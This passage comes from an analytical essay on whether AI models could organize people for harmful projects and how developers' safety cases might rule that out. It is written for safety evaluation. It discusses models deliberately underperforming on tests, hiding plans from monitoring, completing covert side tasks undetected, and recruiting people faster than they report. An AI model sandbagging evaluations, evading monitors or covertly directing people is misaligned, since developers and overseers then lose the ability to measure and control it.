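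Workers' opinions of their AI managers vary. The clerk who ignores some of Luna's orders calls it a "decent manager" and likes its flexibility about time off. Another employee told Pirate Wires that working under "a damn near non-entity" was the easiest job they had ever had. That employee worried more about the shop's finances than about the dismissal. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes other workers who found being managed by an AI "nauseating and disgusting".

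These employees may have kept coming to work because the job was easy and Andon Labs paid them reliably, not because Luna led them well. To find out what Luna contributed, someone would have to run similar shops under human managers, or under no manager, and compare the results. The reverse leadership test would make that comparison with volunteers.

### Controlled studies of narrower roles

Randomized experiments with AI managers have comparison groups, but they usually give the manager very little to do. Cui and Yasseri (2026) put teams of three people under either a human or an AI manager, whose job was to pick the best-performing member for an extra award. Award winners thought better of their manager afterward, and the others thought worse. The experiment gives evidence about how people react to an AI that judges them, but it can't show whether an AI can get a team to do better work,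 because the manager neither planned nor assigned the work.

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral randomly paired people with either another person or an AI agent to produce advertisements. People with an AI partner produced more per person and delegated more of the work than people with a human partner did. The AI agents were teammates, and nobody had to take orders from them, so the experiment did not test what happens when a model delegates work to people. But it suggests that people adapt quickly to working beside an AI, which might make it easier for a model to join a group as an assistant and gradually take over more of the coordination.

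Dong and colleagues' pay experiment has a similar limitation, because its manager set rewards but didn't lead a project. Luna and Mona have much broader jobs than the managers in any of these trials, but there is no control group to compare them with.

### Paid jobs and lawful goals

Andon Labs did much to hold these small teams together. It guaranteed the wages, took on the legal responsibilities and sent someone when the technology failed. The staff had little to fear from cooperating and could quit at any time. A harmful project would usually lack these advantages, and members who began to doubt its purpose or feared arrest would be much harder to keep than a barista whose manager forgets supplies.

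Mistakes with personnel would also do more harm to a group that has to hide. Luna's leniency lost the shop some opening hours, and the dismissed employee could leave freely. A hidden group can't safely tolerate an unreliable member for months, but it can't easily dismiss one either, because a former member may talk. Even at Andon Market, an employee told reporters about the firing within days.

The results from Luna and Mona may understate what a model could do with a committed group. Both had to recruit from the general public and run businesses with hardly any customers. People who already share a goal might tell the model when it forgets something, press each other to finish late work and follow a good plan without being paid. Andon Labs' staff and baristas did some of this for an ordinary wage.

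Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, which chose the businesses, wrote the instructions and decided which events to publicize. The company also has a commercial interest, since in September it announced Pion, a platform that lets other people hand a business over to AI agents. If owners record what the models decide and how often a person has to step in, wider use of Pion could eventually provide the comparisons that one shop and one café can't.

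## Can a safety case rule this capability out?

A safety case probably can't rule this capability out for the strongest current models, but a developer could make a reasonable case for a weaker one. The developer could argue that existing scores already show how well the model organizes people, or could test the ability directly. It could also argue that people would refuse to follow the model, report it or prove unreliable.

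### One general ability behind the scores

Relying on existing scores takes the least work, because the developer doesn't have to run new tests. Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so a model that does badly at biology, hacking and mathematics may well be bad at organizing people too.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models. The median correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 would mean that they put the models in exactly the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

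Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for the pattern behind such agreement. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation, then the next best sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The first of these sums, or components, accounted for about half the variation and gave similar weights to tests as different as science questions, programming and games.

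Some of the other half is noise, but perhaps not all of it. A second, much weaker component gave positive weight to tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and negative weight to vision and very hard mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. The benchmark with the largest weight on it was The Agent Company, which sets office tasks in a simulated software firm. So the general score may be least complete for the work most like an organizer's, though the second component was only borderline significant.

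A correlation of 0.68 also allows many exceptions. If organizing ability were related to general ability that closely, and both followed a bell curve, a model one standard deviation below average in general ability would still have about an 18% chance of being an above-average organizer.

The correlation would be lower still among models of the same age. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. If general ability varied half as much among a developer's current rivals as in the full set, the same relationship would give a correlation of about 0.42.

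Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent one.

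The difference matters for a safety case because, in a contingent world, a developer could get a low biology score by removing dangerous biology from the training data, without making the model any worse at running a team.

Epoch AI suggests telling the two worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained on and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. A leadership test would be a good candidate, but it would have to cover many models. With 10 models and an observed correlation of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.92. With 30 models, it would still run from about 0.45 to 0.85. Measuring each model's leadership accurately could also take hundreds of teams.

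### Failing at hacking and passing at organizing

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't be enough, because an inability argument is about how good a model is, not how it ranks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind Epoch AI's single capability score. It places models and benchmarks on the same scale, so that each model has a capability C and each benchmark has a difficulty D. An S-shaped curve links them:

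expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Suppose a model's capability is 140, a hacking test has a difficulty of 150, an organizing test has a difficulty of 130, and *a* is 0.1 for both. The model should score about 27% at hacking and 73% at organizing. Although both tests would rank every model in the same order, this model would fail the hacking test and do well on the organizing test.

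The developer therefore needs evidence that organizing people is at least as hard for models as the technical tests they fail. The evidence on this is mixed. Models often abandoned their own plans in Civilization, but GPT-5 helped small groups make better decisions without special training in leading them.

For the strongest models, the general factor weakens the developer's case that the capability is absent. If one ability drives performance on every task, a model that scores very well on almost every test is probably also good at organizing people.

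### Does task length measure planning?

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Testers record how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A developer could argue that tests built on long tasks already measure planning, because someone who works on a project for weeks has to decide what to do first, remember what is finished and change course when something fails. METR (2026) cites MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the source code. Current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning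 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

A long time horizon is good evidence that a model can manage its own work, but it isn't a pure measure of planning. If a model has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, its time horizon is about 13.5 hours. Cutting that chance to 1% extends the horizon to 69 hours, even if the model's plans are no better.

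The measure is also based on hours of work and largely leaves out how many people are involved. Settling a quarrel between five colleagues might take a good manager only an hour, so it would count as a short task.

A model's short time horizon is even less reassuring when a person is in charge. A leader who asks the model for advice every morning turns a three-month project into about ninety short tasks. The leader remembers the goal and tells the model what has happened, so the model never has to work alone for long.

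### Leaders and models differ in different ways

Research on people gives some reason to doubt that technical scores are enough. In the puzzle experiment by Weidmann, Xu and Deming, most of the leader effect remained after the researchers accounted for hard skills. If the same were true of models, a developer who knew only their technical scores would miss most of what makes some better leaders than others.

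Organizing ability might follow general ability more closely in models than in people. People differ greatly in patience, confidence and interest in others, while the leading models come from a handful of companies and learn from much of the same text. And leading people through text depends on reading, reasoning and writing, which most benchmarks also require.

Skill at organizing people might also follow programming skill less closely in models than in humans. People usually spend years among teachers and colleagues while learning to program, which teaches them some social skills. A developer can improve a model's programming with huge numbers of automatically graded exercises, but has no comparable supply of exercises in keeping a team together for three months.

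The little evidence so far is mixed. In Andon Labs' replays, more capable models dismissed the unreliable employee more consistently but were no better at choosing a replacement, so organizing people may not be a single ability.

### A sample claim and two harmless tests

A developer who doesn't want to rely on other scores could add a claim about organizing to the safety case. It would have to decide how much to claim. Barrett and colleagues describe the choice between a very strong claim, such as that a system poses no risk at all, and a weaker numerical one that the developer can support with more confidence. A numerical claim makes more sense here, because almost any competent model can help a group a little, if only by writing a timetable. For example:

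> If a group of up to 20 people already has the technical skills for a harmful project, following the model's advice for up to three months would raise the group's chance of success by no more than a tenth, even without safeguards.

A tenth means a rise from 20% to 22%, not from 20% to 30%. The developer could support the claim with two proxy tasks.

One test is a planning exercise about a street festival. The model receives profiles of 12 invented volunteers, a list of 30 jobs and weekly progress reports. One volunteer exaggerates their skills, one report is false, and halfway through, the festival loses its main site. Graders score how well the model assigns the jobs, whether it notices the false report and how it revises the plan. The result supports the claim that the model lacks this capability only if the model does clearly worse than people with ordinary experience of running local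 events.

The other is a trial in which teams of five volunteers spend two weeks producing a guide to their town's history. Every team has a human leader, and a randomly chosen half of the leaders can ask the model for advice. The result supports the claim if it rules out an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations or more in the quality of the guides. Ruling that out would take about 400 teams in each half, by the earlier calculation.

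The tests support the claim only if several side-claims are also true:

| Side-claim | Defeater |
|---|---|
| The two tasks cover everything important that an organizer does | Two weeks is too short to show whether the model can help keep people committed for months |
| The testers got the model's best performance | A daily reminder to check on progress makes it a much better organizer |
| An improvement of less than 0.2 in the guides means at most a tenth more success in a harmful project | A harmful project has more steps that all have to work, so small improvements multiply |
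| Volunteers benefit from the advice as much as committed members would | People who share a goal follow advice more carefully and tell the model what it has forgotten |
| The volunteer leaders are no better than the leaders of dangerous groups | Dangerous groups have worse leaders, who gain more from advice |

The two test results bring the number of components to seven. If the components were independent and the developer were 90% confident in each, it could be only about 48% confident that all seven were true.

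Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outside challengers specifically to find flaws in the argument. They would prioritize defeaters by how much each could damage the argument, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve. Here the daily reminder should come early, because it is plausible and easy to test. The link between a history guide and a harmful project is much harder to check, since nobody can ethically run the harmful project.

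A developer of a leading model might well find that the claim is false. Groups made better decisions with GPT-5, which is no longer a leading model. That result came from short discussions, not long projects, but it makes a negligible effect look unlikely. If the claim is false, the developer would have to rely on safeguards, or show that the groups it is worried about lack something that better organization can't provide.

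### Failing a test sets no ceiling

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, object to any argument of this kind. When a model completes a task, the test sets a lower bound on its capability. But a failure doesn't set an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to know whether they saw the model's best performance.

Their best example comes from hacking. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the same model different software tools, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

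Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may learn missing skills from the material it reads as it works. This is a particular problem for tests of organizing. A model that advises a group for three months can learn who is reliable, who exaggerates and who dislikes whom, but an afternoon's test leaves hardly any time for this. Testers could partly correct for it by giving the model records from the team's previous weeks.

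The margin of safety that Clymer and colleagues recommend is a practical answer to the objection, although it doesn't refute it. In the festival exercise, that margin would require the model to fail even with only four volunteers, eight jobs and no false reports. Similarly, it is reasonable to rely on a bridge that holds several times its expected traffic, even though an engineer can't prove that it will survive every load.

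In the hacking example, a score of 5% seemed to leave a very comfortable margin, but that margin disappeared when someone changed the software around the model. A developer should therefore make the obvious improvements first, such as adding scheduled progress checks and a permanent list of commitments, then measure the margin and compare it with the gain from those improvements. If they raised the model's score from 20% to 30% and the danger level is 50%, the remaining margin is only twice the gain the developer has just achieved.

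Whether the margin is convincing also depends on who might get more out of the model than the testers did. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle assess the risk of misuse, provided the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. A developer has some advantages over an amateur, including versions of the model that don't refuse requests. It loses most of these advantages once the weights are public, and it can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the margin has to cover every later improvement anyone makes.

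Safety margins are least reliable when a misaligned model is acting for itself, because it might underperform on purpose. If it deliberately failed the easy version of the festival exercise, testers would record a wide margin of safety.

### Recruits who refuse, report or fail

The developer could instead concede that the model is a good organizer and argue that people would hinder it. They might refuse to join, report the model to the authorities or do the work badly. This can still be part of an inability argument, because that argument is about what the model could achieve in a realistic setting, which includes real people.

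Reporting could be a powerful protection. If a model needs ten people, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will.

Refusal is weaker protection by itself, because a model can contact many strangers with very little effort. Suppose all 300 people in an experiment refuse an improper request. The true rate of agreement could still be as high as 1%, which would give a model that contacted 10,000 people about 100 recruits.

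But each person the model contacts might also report it. If a fraction c of the people it contacts join and a fraction r report it, then on average it gains c/r recruits before the first report. To average five recruits, joining would have to be five times as common as reporting. The developer therefore needs to estimate both rates and show that someone would take the reports seriously.

Experimenters could study this safely by having a leader, either a person or a model, ask volunteers to break a rule of the experiment, for example by copying another team's confidential answers. The volunteers would have an easy way to report the request, and the experimenters would explain the deception afterward. If volunteers were much more likely to refuse or report a model than a person, that would support the argument. If they treated both alike, a model would face the same obstacles as human leaders,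 who sometimes overcome them.

Cheating in an experiment is a very mild offence. People might report a serious crime much more readily, or they might be too frightened to report it. Court records and developers' records of misuse could help estimate how often people report plots. But investigators are more likely to learn of a plot if someone reported it, so the known plots would make reporting look more common than it is.

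To show that the AI's recruits would fail at the work, the developer would need to run long trials on harmless projects and count dropouts, missed deadlines and uncorrected mistakes. The AI's teams would have to do worse than teams led by humans, because every leader loses some people.

Two defeaters seem especially serious. People can only refuse or report a project they recognize as harmful, and someone with a small part in it may see nothing wrong. The argument is also much weaker for an existing group, which has already recruited its members.

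### The limits behind Anthropic's low risk estimate

Inability arguments still matter for some of the most capable models. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, so it includes no new tests of organizing or anything else.

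Anthropic divides its argument in that report into eight main claims, none of which is about directing people. The claim about capability is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Another claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient. If that modelling left out an important way of causing harm, this is the claim a critic could challenge.

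Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Mythos Preview, is more specific. It explains that Anthropic generally relies only on limits related to covert activity and reliability. It focuses on three abilities, which an organizer would need in some situations and not in others:

| Ability | Anthropic's findings for Mythos Preview | When an organizer would need it |
|---|---|---|
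| Opaque reasoning: thinking through a complex task without writing the thoughts down | Sophisticated step-by-step reasoning probably shows up in the model's written reasoning | When someone who might object is reading that reasoning |
| Secret keeping | With long written reasoning, it completed hidden side tasks undetected about 3.8% of the time on one test, up from roughly zero | When the members don't know the real goal |
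| Careful and decisive action | It couldn't reliably pick good opportunities for covert action | When a badly timed move would expose the project |

Anthropic considers this moderately strong evidence that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex covert tasks. But it acknowledges that none of the tests matches the specific harmful tasks it is worried about, and that most involved no extra training to bring out the model's best performance. It also acknowledges that it can't rule out that the model deliberately underperformed.

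These limits cover part of the danger from organizing people. A misaligned model inside Anthropic would have to hide its plans from the company's monitoring while sending people instructions, and a model that can't keep secrets would probably give itself away. But if an employee took the suspicious step for it, the model would have to hide only its request, which might be easier than hiding a complicated technical task.

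The limits are much less reassuring when a group deliberately uses a model as its adviser. The model doesn't have to hide the plan from the people who asked for it, and if they run a downloaded model on their own computers, no developer is monitoring its use. Anthropic's April assessment excludes intentional misuse, so it doesn't cover this case. A developer can't reuse the same evidence to cover it, because a model that is very bad at keeping secrets could still be very good at assigning work.

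The argument from limited capability has also narrowed as models have improved. In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require a model to work reliably and undetected for a long time. By April 2026, it described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a specialist hours or days. Much of the remaining reassurance came from the model's weakness at acting covertly.

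With much better access to Anthropic's private data, METR has since examined a different risk, that models will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could check the models against a threshold because Anthropic had already set one for that ability. A developer that wanted the same kind of warning about organizing ability would have to choose a threshold and start measuring before its models reached it.
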